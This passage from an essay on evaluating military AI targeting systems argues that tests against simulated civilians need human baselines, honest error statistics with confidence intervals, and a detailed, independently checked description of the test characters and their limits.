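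Supporters of military AI sometimes argue that a machine need only make fewer mistakes than people. The crews who misread the convoy in Uruzgan show that people make mistakes, but the comparison requires a human score from the same test, with the same simulated civilians, video and time limit. It also requires evidence about errors, not speed. The Pentagon has reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time does not make the information better.

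The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Shoker and Dorsey also want tests, only more demanding ones. A bad score can be enough to rule out a use. If a vehicle selects a fifth of the simulated farmers as targets in good light, no legal argument about context will make it fit to choose its own targets in a farming village. A good score supports only the narrower claim that this version of the system, with these operators at this pace, selected civilians of these kinds at no more than a certain rate. Lawyers can use that claim as one fact in a review, but they would still need evidence that the place of use resembles the test, and commanders would still have to judge each attack.

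### Describing the simulated civilians

That narrower statement requires a description of the civilians. Suppose the team tests the vehicle on 60 different characters, five times each. The vehicle selects one of them, a man with a hoe, in four of his five appearances, and the operator stops three of the attacks. The team could truthfully report one wrongful engagement in 300 encounters. It would be more useful to report that the software selected one of the 60 civilians, that the true rate for similar people could be nearly 8 percent at 95 percent confidence, and that one of the four mistakes got past the operator.

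It would then describe the 60 civilians. Twelve might be children, the youngest four years old, and none might use a wheelchair. Nine might carry long tools, which would make the failure rate one in nine for that group. Readers would need to know whether the designers based the characters' clothes and movements on residents, role players or a commercial library, and whether the engineers had seen any of the characters during development. They would also need to know how many people played fighters, how many fighters the vehicle missed at the same setting, and what the operators knew about the test.

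The report should list behavior the characters never showed, such as surrendering, carrying the wounded or running from shellfire, because a reader will otherwise assume the score covers it. Where secrecy allows, the team can let an outside group see the characters and replay the recordings. If the team must keep the characters secret so that engineers can't train on them, it can give the outside group a sealed set and ask it to add a few dozen characters of its own. If the vehicle does much worse on the new ones, the original 60 were too easy or the engineers knew them too well.
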